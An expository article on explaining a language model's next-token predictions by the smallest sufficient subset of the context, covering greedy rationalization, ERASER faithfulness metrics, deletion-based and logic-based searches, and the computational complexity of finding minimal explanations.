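# The smallest sufficient part of a context as an explanation of a language model's next-token prediction

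## Next-token predictions, rationales and what "sufficient" means

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it adds them one at a time. At each step it takes all the tokens so far, the context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, and the token with the highest probability is the top-ranked one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text:

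p(y₁, …, y_T) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

Given the context "The loud and hungry dogs", a language model might rank "bark" first as the next token. All five words enter the computation, but most readers would guess that "and" contributes little and "dogs" a lot. One way to explain the prediction is to list a few context words from which the model would still predict "bark". Such a list is a rationale, a subset of the context offered as the explanation of one prediction. Here, "bark" is the target token.

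A short rationale is easier to read than a long one, so a natural candidate is the shortest that works. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, turned this into an optimization problem. Among all subsets S of the context, find one with the fewest tokens such that the target is still top-ranked when the model receives S alone:

minimize |S| subject to argmax_y p(y | S) = target

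A context of five words has 32 subsets, and each additional word doubles that number. The search also has to start again for every predicted token, such as the word after "bark", because each has its own context and needs its own rationale.

### Where the word "rationale" comes from

The term "rationale" is older than modern language models. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko introduced rationales in 2007 as stretches of text that human annotators highlighted to support their labels, according to *HateXplain* (2020), a paper on hate-speech detection. The highlights were meant to help train better classifiers. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola had a program select the words without learning from human highlights. They required a rationale to be short, coherent and sufficient for the prediction in place of the full text.

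Their test case was beer reviews with separate star ratings for look, smell and so on. For a five-star look, a good rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The system has two parts. A generator selects words from the review, and an encoder predicts the rating from the selected words alone. Training adjusts both parts to reduce a single cost:

cost = (error of the predicted rating)² + λ₁ · (number of selected words) + λ₂ · (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

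The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term favors phrases over scattered words. For the beer's appearance, 96% of the words that the best version selected were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based baseline.

Moving the idea to next-token prediction changes two things. A review has one label and one rationale, while a text has a prediction at every token. Lei and colleagues also trained the predictor together with the selector, whereas Vafa and colleagues search for rationales of an existing language model, which they first train a little further. Joint training carries a risk, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) illustrate in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* with a negative beer review whose selected rationale is a single hyphen. The predictor still gets the label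 right because the selector and predictor have, in effect, been trained to use the hyphen as a code for "negative".

A rationale in this sense is a subset of the input, not a reason that a model writes out. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) calls such subsets highlights and distinguishes them from free-text explanations. One of its examples pairs a dog running on a track with the claim that it runs around his yard, and the label is "contradiction". The free-text explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. A highlight can mark words like "track" and "yard" but cannot state that fact. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, is also free text. Those steps become context for the tokens after them, however, so a rationale for the final answer may well include some of their words. The paper also reports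 that Jacovi and Goldberg prefer the term "highlights" because "rationale" suggests a human-like intent that a selection of words does not have.

### Sufficient and necessary words

A subset of the context is sufficient if the model, given only that subset, still ranks the target token first. The full context is trivially sufficient, but checking a smaller subset requires running the model on it. In Vafa and colleagues' barking dogs example, the probability of "bark" is 0.04 given "The" and "dogs", 0.13 given "hungry" and "dogs", and 0.41 given "loud" and "dogs". These figures illustrate one step of greedy rationalization, a search that adds one token at a time. "Loud" and "dogs" are sufficient only if every other token has a probability below 0.41. The target's probability by itself guarantees that it ranks first only when it is above one half.

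Some researchers define "sufficient" more strictly. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls a set of input features a sufficient reason if fixing those features keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. In the running example, "loud" and "dogs" would have to yield "bark" no matter which words filled the other three positions. A weaker version requires the prediction to hold for a chosen share of the ways of filling those positions, such as 70%.

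A context word is necessary if the model no longer predicts the target when that word is removed from the full context. A word can also be necessary relative to a smaller set of words that preserves the prediction, if the set no longer does so without it. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) uses this relative sense for image classifiers. A word that is necessary in the relative sense can easily be dispensable in the full context.

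Two toy models illustrate this, each with a context of three words, A, B and C. The either-word model predicts the target if A or B is present. The both-words model predicts it only if A and B are both present. C has no effect on either model's prediction.

| Words the model receives | Either-word model | Both-words model |
|---|---|---|
| none | not sufficient | not sufficient |
| {A} | **sufficient, smallest** | not sufficient |
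| {B} | **sufficient, smallest** | not sufficient |
| {C} | not sufficient | not sufficient |
| {A, B} | sufficient | **sufficient, smallest** |
| {A, C} | sufficient | not sufficient |
| {B, C} | sufficient | not sufficient |
| {A, B, C} | sufficient | sufficient |

Now remove single words from the full context:

| Word removed | Either-word model | Both-words model |
|---|---|---|
| A | still predicts the target | prediction changes |
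| B | still predicts the target | prediction changes |
| C | still predicts the target | still predicts the target |

In the both-words model, the two tables agree because A and B make up the smallest sufficient subset and are also the words whose removal changes the prediction. In the either-word model, the tables disagree. Removing any single word leaves the prediction unchanged, so the removal test doesn't distinguish A and B from C, even though {A} and {B} are each sufficient. A is necessary relative to the set {A}, but not in the full context, where B is sufficient without it.

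Philosophers call this pattern overdetermination. In the counterfactual theory that David Lewis formalized, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most causal methods for interpreting neural networks assume this theory and therefore systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient alone. Removing A and B together would reveal them, but a researcher has to know to test that pair. Methods that average a word's effect over many subsets, such as Shapley values, do detect both words.

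Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a contrastive reason if altering them can change the prediction. A sufficient reason is a set that is enough to keep the prediction the same. If altering a word here just means deleting it, the either-word model has one-word sufficient subsets, and changing its prediction takes two deletions. These numbers are reversed in the both-words model, where a sufficient subset needs two words and one deletion changes the prediction.

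### Three meanings of "minimal"

People who look for short explanations tend to call the result "minimal", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

- A **smallest** sufficient subset has the fewest tokens of any sufficient subset.
- An **irreducible** sufficient subset has no proper subset that is also sufficient.
- A **one-minimal** subset is sufficient and stops being so if any single token is removed.

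The toy models are too simple to separate these senses of "minimal", because {A} and {B} in the either-word model, and {A, B} in the both-words model, satisfy all of them. An example from Bassan and colleagues, restated in the terms of the toy models, separates smallest from irreducible. In it, the target follows if A is present, or if B and C are both present. The smallest sufficient subset is {A}, but {B, C} is also irreducible, since neither B nor C is sufficient alone, and it is twice the size. A search that only removes words can therefore end at {B, C} without revealing that a smaller sufficient subset exists.

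This depends only on the order of the search. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with a small decision tree that has three input features, where a set counts as sufficient if it preserves the prediction for at least 70% of the possible values of the rest. A search that starts from all three features and tries to drop the third first will succeed, because the remaining pair scores 75%. It can't then drop either of the other two, because alone they score 60% and about 56%, so it stops with two features. But the third feature alone scores exactly 70%, so it would have been a smaller sufficient set.

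A set can be one-minimal without being irreducible only if adding a word can undo a prediction. Suppose that A points to the target, and that B and C are two negations that cancel each other. The model predicts the target from A alone and from all three words, but not from A with only one negation or from any set without A. Removing any one word from {A, B, C} makes the prediction fail, so the full set is one-minimal. It is not irreducible, because {A} is sufficient.

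If adding words never undoes a prediction, a one-minimal set cannot contain a smaller sufficient set. Suppose a sufficient set S contains a smaller sufficient set T. If we remove a word of S that is not in T, the remaining words still include T and are still sufficient, so S was not one-minimal. Izza and colleagues note that adding words never undoes a prediction under the strict guarantee, but it can under the 70% version. The difference may be slight in practice. They cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the one-minimal explanations were also irreducible. That result may not hold for language, where many words reverse what came before.

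One-minimality is useful because it takes few runs of the model to check. For a rationale of 20 tokens, 20 runs are enough. Establishing irreducibility with no assumption about how words interact may require trying all of the rationale's proper subsets, of which there are more than a million. The notion of one-minimality comes from software engineering. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) reports that programmers first used a technique called delta debugging to cut long bug reports for the Mozilla browser down to the few lines that still triggered the failure. One-minimality and irreducibility are easy to confuse. An early paper on the technique, *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, defines "minimal" as irreducible but then explains it as one-minimal. Khadka and colleagues, who apply delta debugging to image classifiers, state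 that a one-minimal set need not be the smallest. They accept this because finding the smallest is NP-hard (no known method is efficient in every case).

There can be more than one smallest sufficient subset, as {A} and {B} show, and sometimes there are a great many. Bassan and colleagues give the example of a majority vote. If all 17 votes are "yes", any nine of them are enough to fix the outcome, so there are 24,310 smallest sufficient subsets. Vafa and colleagues accept whichever solution they find. Seeing only one such subset doesn't show that the words outside it had no influence.

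### Faithful, plausible, and how ERASER scores a rationale

A rationale can be good in two quite different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Neither implies the other. They describe a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that sounds right and has little to do with how the program reached its output. That may be the worst case of all, since the explanation earns trust that it does not deserve. The hyphen in the beer review errs in the opposite direction: no person would accept it as a reason, and the predictor really did use nothing else. (Even there the faithfulness is partial, because the generator had read the whole review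 before it picked the hyphen.)

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark that measures both qualities. It collects seven datasets of text classification and question answering in which people have marked the supporting passages. To measure plausibility, it compares a model's rationale with the human one, for example by dividing the number of tokens in both by the number in either. If the human rationale is "loud", "hungry" and "dogs" and the model's is "loud" and "dogs", the overlap is 2/3.

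ERASER has two metrics for faithfulness. Let x be the full input, r the rationale, x∖r the input without the rationale, and m(·)ⱼ the model's probability for class j, the class it predicted from the full input. For a language model, x is the context and j is the target token.

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

The sufficiency metric is the drop in probability when the model sees only the rationale, so a low score is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model sees everything except the rationale, so a high score is good. To illustrate both metrics, suppose each toy model gives the target a probability of 0.9 when it predicts the target and 0.1 when it does not.

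| Model and rationale | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Either-word, {A} | 0 | 0 |
| Either-word, {A, B} | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both-words, {A} | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both-words, {A, B} | 0 | 0.8 |

In the either-word model, the smallest sufficient subset {A} gets a perfect sufficiency score but zero for comprehensiveness, because B remains in the context and is enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness rewards a rationale for including all the evidence, but a rationale kept as short as possible leaves out repeated evidence. In the both-words model, {A} scores as well on comprehensiveness as {A, B}, although {A} alone is not enough for the prediction.

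Either score can also be negative. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) give a film review in which the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone make "positive" more probable than the whole sentence does. They suggest reading the sufficiency metric as the impact of the words outside the rationale, and they warn that removing those words often leaves ungrammatical fragments on which models behave irregularly.

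ERASER measures sufficiency as a difference in probability, while the definition of a sufficient subset is a yes-or-no test of rank, so the two can give different results. Suppose the probability of "bark" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when only the rationale remains, but no other token rises above 0.2. The rationale passes the rank test, but its ERASER score is a poor 0.6. If "bark" instead falls from 0.35 to 0.33 while "howl" rises to 0.34, the score is an excellent 0.02, but the rationale fails the rank test because "howl" now ranks first.

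## The case for the smallest sufficient subset

Vafa and colleagues chose the rank test as the constraint on their search, which looks for the fewest context tokens that still pass it. The constraint is meant to keep the explanation faithful to the model. If a model still ranks "bark" first when given only "loud" and "dogs", those two words carry enough information for this prediction, judged by the model's own ranking. Checking this takes one run of the model and doesn't require an annotator to agree that the words are good reasons.

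The subset needs to be small because sufficiency alone is too easy to achieve. The full context is always sufficient, but a reader who gets back all 500 tokens learns nothing about which ones mattered. Requiring the smallest sufficient subset also ensures that every token in it is necessary given the others, because if one could be removed, the rest would form a smaller sufficient subset.

The definition uses only output probabilities. It needs no gradients or attention weights, so it applies to any language model that returns a next-token distribution for whichever tokens it receives. (Most models have little practice with texts full of holes, and Vafa and colleagues fine-tune theirs for this before they search.)

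### The same problem in classifiers

Lei and colleagues had no such constraint. Their cost for beer reviews adds up the prediction error and a price for each selected word, and training looks for the best compromise. The two approaches are closer than they look. Leave out the term that favors phrases, and let a selector q choose a subset S of each input at random, with some probability for each subset. Training then tries to maximize the average, over the subsets that q draws, of

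g(S) = log p(y | S) − λ|S|

where y is the label and λ is the price of a word. For a given input and a fixed predictor, that average is

Σ_S q(S) · g(S) ≤ max_S g(S)

The inequality holds because the probabilities q(S) add up to one, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. A deterministic selector that always picks the subset with the highest g(S) reaches this maximum, so no random selector can do better. The classifier problem therefore becomes a search for one best subset per input, as in the sequential objective, but with a per-word penalty instead of the constraint that Vafa and colleagues use.

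That price is awkward to set. A word is worth including only if it multiplies the target's probability by more than e^λ. Suppose that the target has a probability of 0.1 given no words, 0.4 given the best single word and 0.9 given the best pair, and that further words add nothing. The optimum then depends on λ:

| Price per word (λ) | Best subset | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.81 | the pair | 0.9 |
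| 0.81 to 1.39 | the single word | 0.4 |
| above 1.39 | no words | 0.1 |

If the target needs a probability above one half to rank first, only the first row gives a sufficient subset. The constrained version returns the pair and has no λ to tune.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, reran Lei and colleagues' method on five text classification datasets and had to search extensively for penalty weights that worked. This method and a later one of the same family tended to select either the complete text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the selections to a preset length to make the comparison fair. The results of Lei and colleagues' method also depended heavily on the random seed. On a dataset of movie-review sentences, with a fifth of each text selected, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with 1 as the best) ranged from 0.49 to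 0.83 over five seeds. The best version of Jain and colleagues' own method, which trains the selecting and predicting parts separately, stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

All this would be harder with a language model. A classifier's selector makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices for a 1,000-word review, but a selector for every prediction in a 1,000-token text would have to make 499,500. Joint training also produces a new predictor, which is little help to someone who wants to explain the model they already have. Vafa and colleagues search for the subset instead of training a selector.

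### Greedy rationalization step by step

Trying every subset is out of the question for all but the shortest contexts, so the search has to be approximate. Greedy rationalization builds the rationale one token at a time:

1. Start with the last token of the context and run the model on it alone.
2. If the target ranks first, stop.
3. Otherwise, try each of the remaining tokens in turn. Run the model on the current rationale plus that token, and record the target's probability.
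4. Add the token that gave the highest probability, and return to step 2.

The subset automatically includes the last token because transformers compute the next-token distribution at that token's position, so without "dogs" there is no position from which to predict "bark".

In Vafa and colleagues' example, the rationale for "bark" starts as "dogs". The search then adds "loud", which raises the probability of "bark" the most, to 0.41. If no other token has a probability above 0.41, the search stops with a two-word rationale. If "howl" has a probability of 0.45, the search goes on to try "The", "and" and "hungry" alongside "loud" and "dogs".

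The search always returns a sufficient subset, because in the worst case it adds the entire context, from which the target ranks first by assumption. It also judges each candidate together with the tokens already chosen, so it doesn't add the same evidence twice. In the either-word model, the search stops once it has added A, so it never adds B.

Steps 2 and 4 of the procedure are slightly mismatched, because step 2 uses the word's rank and step 4 uses its probability. Suppose one candidate raises "bark" to 0.41 and "howl" to 0.45, and another raises "bark" to 0.35 but leaves every other word below 0.2. Greedy rationalization takes the first candidate because it gives "bark" a higher probability, even though the second would end the search immediately.

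### What the search costs

Suppose the context has t tokens and the finished rationale has m. Going from k tokens to k + 1 means trying t − k candidates, so the whole search takes at most mt runs of the model. A transformer's attention mechanism compares the tokens with one another, so its computation grows with the square of their number. No run includes more than m tokens, so each takes O(m²) operations, and the whole search takes O(m³t).

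The m² factor assumes that the model receives only the tokens under test. If each run instead processes the full text with the unused words masked, it requires on the order of t² comparisons, and the total rises to O(mt³). For a context of 100 tokens and a rationale of 10, the search makes 855 runs after the first. These runs take about 36,000 token-to-token comparisons with short inputs and about 8.6 million with full-length inputs. To establish that ten tokens is the minimum, an exhaustive search would have to rule out about 187 billion smaller subsets that include the last token.

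With short inputs, the method takes little enough compute to explain many predictions. Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, applied the algorithm unchanged to two models that write code, and sorted the tokens in the rationales into programming categories. Over about 12,000 sequences from one of them, codeparrot-small, indentation and punctuation appeared far more often than conditional logic. Part of their argument for greedy rationalization is that it takes less compute than KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. By their formula, KernelSHAP takes about 3,048 runs of the model for a context of 500 tokens. But greedy rationalization needs nearly 500 runs for every token it adds, so by the seventh addition it has used more runs than KernelSHAP, though on much shorter inputs.

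Their models are also small, with 110 million and 400 million parameters. The number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the context, and finding a ten-token rationale for a prediction that follows 100,000 tokens would take about 900,000 runs.

### When greedy search misses the smallest subset

Greedy rationalization doesn't guarantee the smallest subset that preserves the prediction, although Khati and colleagues describe its output that way. At each step, it measures only the effect of adding one more token, so it can miss words that help only in combination.

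In this example, the vocabulary has two words, so the target ranks first exactly when its probability is above one half. This removes the mismatch between probability and rank. The context is A, B, C and a last token that every rationale includes. C is a weak hint, while A and B are informative only together, like two halves of a name.

| Words added to the last token | Target's probability |
|---|---|
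| none | 0.1 |
| A or B alone | 0.1 |
| C alone | 0.4 |
| C with either A or B | 0.45 |
| A and B | **0.9** |
| A, B and C | **0.9** |

The search adds C first, since 0.4 is higher than 0.1. Next it adds A or B, which are tied, and reaches 0.45. That is still too low, so it adds the remaining word and stops at 0.9. It has added three words where two suffice. Anyone who reads the order of selection as an order of importance will rank C first, though C contributes nothing to the final prediction.

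The result isn't even one-minimal, since C can be removed without any loss. A final pass that tries to delete each token in turn would remove C, and would take one extra run per token. But such a pass can only shorten the rationale the search found. Suppose the context also contains D, E and F, which together bring the target to 0.6, while no two of them bring it above one half. If the search happens to add D, E and F in turn, the resulting rationale is irreducible even though {A, B} is smaller.

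### Deleting words instead of adding them

For this reason, the method in *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which is for classifiers and similar models, starts with the complete input. At each step it masks the feature whose loss lowers the model's score the least, until all are masked. It then restores the features in reverse order until the score reaches a chosen threshold. In the example above, it masks C first because the probability stays at 0.9 without C, and it ends up with A and B. The method can measure the contribution of words that work jointly because it tests each one while its partners are still present.

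Carter and colleagues keep deleting after the score drops below the threshold because it can recover later, for example when the search deletes the second of two canceling negations. They prove that the result is one-minimal. It is also the smallest sufficient subset that the search passed through, though not necessarily the smallest overall.

Deleting parts of the context one at a time can miss the smallest sufficient subset even when adding them one at a time would find it. Suppose that A alone gives the target a probability of 0.6, that B and C together give it 0.9 with or without A, and that neither B nor C helps without the other. Deletion discards A first, because the probability stays at 0.9, and ends with {B, C}. Greedy rationalization, which adds parts instead, finds A in its first step.

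The larger obstacle for language models is the amount of computation. Removing tokens one at a time from a 100-token context, while always keeping the last token, takes 4,950 model runs, most of them on long inputs, and about 24.5 million token-to-token comparisons. The search that built up a ten-token rationale needed 36,000 comparisons.

Carter and colleagues also handle repeated evidence by masking each sufficient subset they find and searching the remaining features for another. They stop when the remaining features no longer support the decision. For the either-word model, this gives {A} and then {B}. In one beer review, it found three separate groups of words, each enough for a positive aroma rating.

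They return nothing when the model would reach the same decision from an average, uninformative input, on the grounds that no particular feature is then responsible. Greedy rationalization has no such rule. If a model would predict "the" after almost anything, the search stops at its first step and returns the last token of the context, which looks like evidence that this token mattered.

Work on reasoning models has since returned to deletion. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) starts from a complete chain of reasoning and repeatedly removes the token whose deletion least harms a likelihood-based objective. It rescores the remaining tokens after each removal, so a token's rank can reflect its interactions with others. The paper describes this as a myopic approximation that isn't guaranteed to find an optimal subset, and leaves beam search to future work.

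Beam search keeps several partial rationales at each step. Keeping two would be enough for the A, B and C example. After the first step the search would hold {C} and either {A} or {B}, and it would reach {A, B} from the second of these at the next step. Swapping tokens also works, since replacing C with B in {A, C} raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.9. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability* (2021) introduces several similar searches, including one guided by gradients and one that runs local searches in parallel. None of these methods can rule out a smaller subset that it has not tested.

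### What counts as the same prediction

Even a better search needs a criterion for when a prediction has stayed the same, and top rank is only one option. It needs no threshold, and it matches greedy decoding (unrelated to greedy rationalization), in which the model always outputs the top-ranked token. But many applications sample the next token according to its probability. If the sampled token is ranked third, even the full context fails the rank test, and the definition provides no rationale for that token.

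Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Short-Context Dominance*, a study of how much recent text a model needs for its predictions. They look for the shortest sufficient stretch rather than arbitrary subsets, but they face the same choice of criterion. Their first criterion requires the target to rank first and lead the runner-up by at least 0.2. This excludes near-ties, in which almost any change to the context could reverse the order. Short stretches still dominated when they repeated the measurement with margins of 0.05 and 0.1.

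Carter and colleagues require the score to reach a fixed threshold, such as 0.85 for a positive aroma rating. This suits a classifier with two outcomes, but language models often spread their probability over many reasonable words, so a target with a probability of 0.35 given the full context may never reach the threshold.

These criteria all concern a single token. A stricter option is to preserve the whole distribution. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which is about classifiers, defines a sufficient rationale as one that gives exactly the same output distribution as the full input. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, exact equality is hopeless, because deleting almost any word will shift some probability slightly and only the full context will pass. Vakilian and colleagues allow a tolerance. If p is the distribution from the full context, q the one from the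 shortened context and r the average of the two, they compute the Jensen–Shannon distance,

distance(p, q) = √( ½ Σ p log(p/r) + ½ Σ q log(q/r) )

where the sums run over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with no token in common. A shortened context is sufficient if the distance is at most 0.2, or 0.1 in a stricter version.

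The two made-up cases where the rank test and ERASER's sufficiency score gave different results, and a third, show how far the criteria can disagree. Any probability not listed is on other words. In the last two cases, it is divided among those words in the same proportions before and after.

| Full context | Rationale only | Ranks first | At least 0.5 | Leads by 0.2 | Distance at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
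| "bark" 0.90 | "bark" 0.30, runner-up 0.20 | yes | no | no | no (at least 0.45) |
| "bark" 0.35, "howl" 0.30 | "bark" 0.33, "howl" 0.34 | no | no | no | yes (0.03) |
| "bark" 0.55, "howl" 0.40 | "bark" 0.90, "howl" 0.05 | yes | yes | yes | no (0.31) |

The last row is the biggest problem for the rank test. The model gave two words similar probabilities, but the rationale leaves out the context that supported "howl". All three single-token criteria accept this rationale, and a reader would think the model had clearly favored one word. The rationale in the second row reproduces the model's uncertainty almost perfectly, yet it fails the rank test because of a difference of 0.01.

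The stricter criterion tends to require more text. Vakilian and colleagues found that with a tolerance of 0.2, most predictions still needed only a short stretch, although the skew toward short stretches was weaker than under the single-token criterion. With a tolerance of 0.1, the lengths varied more, and many predictions needed either very little text or nearly all of it. This split came mainly from the shorter texts. The results also depended on the decoding method. Greedy decoding treats the top-ranked token as having all the probability, so the distance is either 0 or 0.83, and the test only checks whether the subset and the full context give the same top-ranked token. The tighter tolerance was harder to meet with sampling methods that keep more candidate tokens.

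Criteria based on confidence are also easier to game than the rank test. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that improves a model's scores on the ERASER metrics without changing its predictions or explanations. It improves the sufficiency score by making the model barely confident on full texts. If a two-class model gives its chosen class 0.51 on the full text and 1.0 on the rationale, its sufficiency score is −0.49, which is better than the 0 of a rationale that preserves the probability exactly. Changing the model's confidence without changing the ranking does not affect the rank test. DeYoung and colleagues, who designed the metrics, did not claim they were the best possible.

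The choice of target also matters. Lei and colleagues wanted a rationale to give nearly the same prediction as the full review, but their training loss compares the prediction with the rating the reviewer gave. These aims conflict whenever the model is wrong about the full text, because a selection that corrects the mistake then has a lower loss than one that reproduces it. Vakilian and colleagues avoid the conflict by keeping only cases in which the model correctly predicts the next word of the document. Someone investigating an error instead needs the target to be the wrong token that the model ranked first, and needs a rationale that leads the model to the same mistake.

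## The case for a guarantee over all missing words

Greedy rationalization and similar methods test a rationale with the other words removed. Researchers who use formal logic to explain classifiers require the prediction to hold whatever the other inputs are, which is a stricter test. "Loud" and "dogs" fail this test even if the model predicts "bark" from those two words alone, because different words in the other three positions could make the context "The loud vendor's hot dogs".

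An explanation with this guarantee works as a rule, because every input that matches it gets the same prediction. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an explanation that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one, and so doesn't show why the bank declined. The guarantee rules out such explanations. It also avoids the question of how a model should treat a missing word, since every input it covers is complete.

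### Sufficient reasons and abductive explanations

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, treat a classifier as a logical formula. One of their examples decides on college admissions:

admit = passed exam AND (applied before OR high grades OR work experience)

Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades aren't high. Two sets of facts about him each guarantee admission: the exam with the earlier application, and the exam with the work experience. Logicians call these sets prime implicants. Each one implies the outcome, and would stop doing so if it lost any of its facts. Darwiche and Hirth call them sufficient reasons for the decision. (In their usage a sufficient reason is always irreducible, whereas many other researchers apply the term to any set with the guarantee.)

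A single sufficient reason can leave out something important. A second classifier in the paper also accepts a rich hometown in place of high grades or experience. Susan passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich town. Changing her hometown would not change the decision, because her grades would still get her in. But the exam and the hometown together are one of her sufficient reasons, which exposes the classifier's bias. Darwiche and Hirth therefore define a complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". A fact is necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, as the exam does in both of Greg's.

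Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, applied this kind of explanation to neural networks. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to facts that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, and an abductive explanation is a set of input values that, together with the network's own equations, logically implies it. The method translates the network into constraints for a general-purpose solver, then goes through the features one by one:

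1. Release one feature, so that it can take any value.
2. Ask the solver whether any values of the released features change the prediction.
3. If so, return the feature to its original value. If not, leave it released.

The features still fixed at their original values after the pass form an irreducible explanation. One pass is enough because fixing more features never breaks a strict guarantee. A feature that can't be freed early in the pass therefore can't be freed later, when fewer others are fixed.

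As in other deletion searches, the result depends on the order in which parts are tried for deletion. In one test on images of handwritten digits, a pass from the top left to the bottom right produced explanations made of pixels from the lower part of the image. Starting with the pixels far from the center produced different, equally valid explanations.

Finding the smallest explanation takes another kind of search. Suppose again that the target follows if A is present, or if B and C both are. The solver first changes the prediction by altering all three words, so any explanation must keep at least one of them. The program tries {B}, and the solver changes the prediction by altering A and C, so any explanation must also keep A or C. The program then tries {C}, and the solver changes the prediction by altering A and B, so any explanation must also keep A or B. A is now the only single word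 that meets every requirement, and the solver cannot change the prediction while A stays, so {A} is the smallest explanation. Each requirement comes from a set of words that changes the prediction when altered, which is what erasure methods look for. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features.

Ignatiev and his coauthors tested both searches on networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. For one dataset, the networks predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 questions. Irreducible explanations contained 4.6 votes on average, and the smallest contained 3.5. Explanations were much longer on other datasets. Across all the tables of 9 to 32 features, irreducible explanations kept about 60% of the features on average. For digit images, they kept 64% of the 784 pixels and took about 53 seconds each to find,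 while no search for a smallest explanation finished within an hour.

Explanations with 500 pixels are hard to read, and Izza, Huang and colleagues call size arguably the most visible drawback of the approach. The problem is likely to be worse for language models, because a free position can hold any token in the vocabulary. In a chat model, several free positions could even spell out an instruction to write some other word. Few subsets much shorter than the full context would guarantee the same prediction whatever filled the free positions.

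### Baseline, probabilistic and robust sufficiency

Weaker guarantees allow shorter explanations. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three forms of sufficiency by what replaces the inputs outside the subset S. Let x be the full input, z the replacement values, and f(x_S; z) the prediction when the inputs in S keep their values from x and the others take their values from z.

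| Form | What fills the other positions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one fixed z, such as a mask token everywhere | f(x_S; z) = f(x) |
| Probabilistic | z drawn from a chosen distribution | f(x_S; z) = f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Robust | every z in a chosen region around x | f(x_S; z) = f(x) every time |

If the region in the robust form is unlimited, the form becomes the strict guarantee of Darwiche and Hirth. Greedy rationalization uses a baseline test, because it treats all tokens outside the rationale the same way, by leaving them out. "Loud" and "dogs" can pass that test even though "The loud vendor's hot dogs" breaks the strict guarantee.

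When the region is small, though, the robust test can be easier to pass than the baseline test. Anchors, a widely used method, searches for a few features that preserve the prediction with high probability. On handwritten digits, 97.5% of its subsets still gave the same prediction after an attack program made small changes to the other pixels, but only 16.1% did when all the other pixels were set to zero. Small changes leave most of the digit visible, so the prediction doesn't depend on the subset alone, and a claim of robustness means little without the size of the region.

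### How hard the search is

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the input, for example with the square of the number of tokens. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution, even if finding one may take much longer. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and an efficient method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

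Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove how hard it is to find the smallest subset of each form for networks of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron.

- In the baseline form, the problem is NP-complete. Checking one candidate takes a single run of the model, so the difficulty comes from the number of candidates.
- In the robust form, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most experts believe is harder. The problem resembles a game in which one player picks a subset and an opponent then picks the replacement words. Even checking one candidate means ruling out every reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three free positions allow 125 trillion replies.
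- In the probabilistic form, it is NP^PP-hard. Here, checking one candidate means working out what share of the replies leave the prediction unchanged, which is a counting problem.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared networks with simpler models under the strict guarantee, for inputs made up of yes-or-no features:

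| Model | Checking one subset | Finding the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a single weighted sum) | efficient | efficient |
| Decision tree | efficient | NP-complete |
| Multilayer ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

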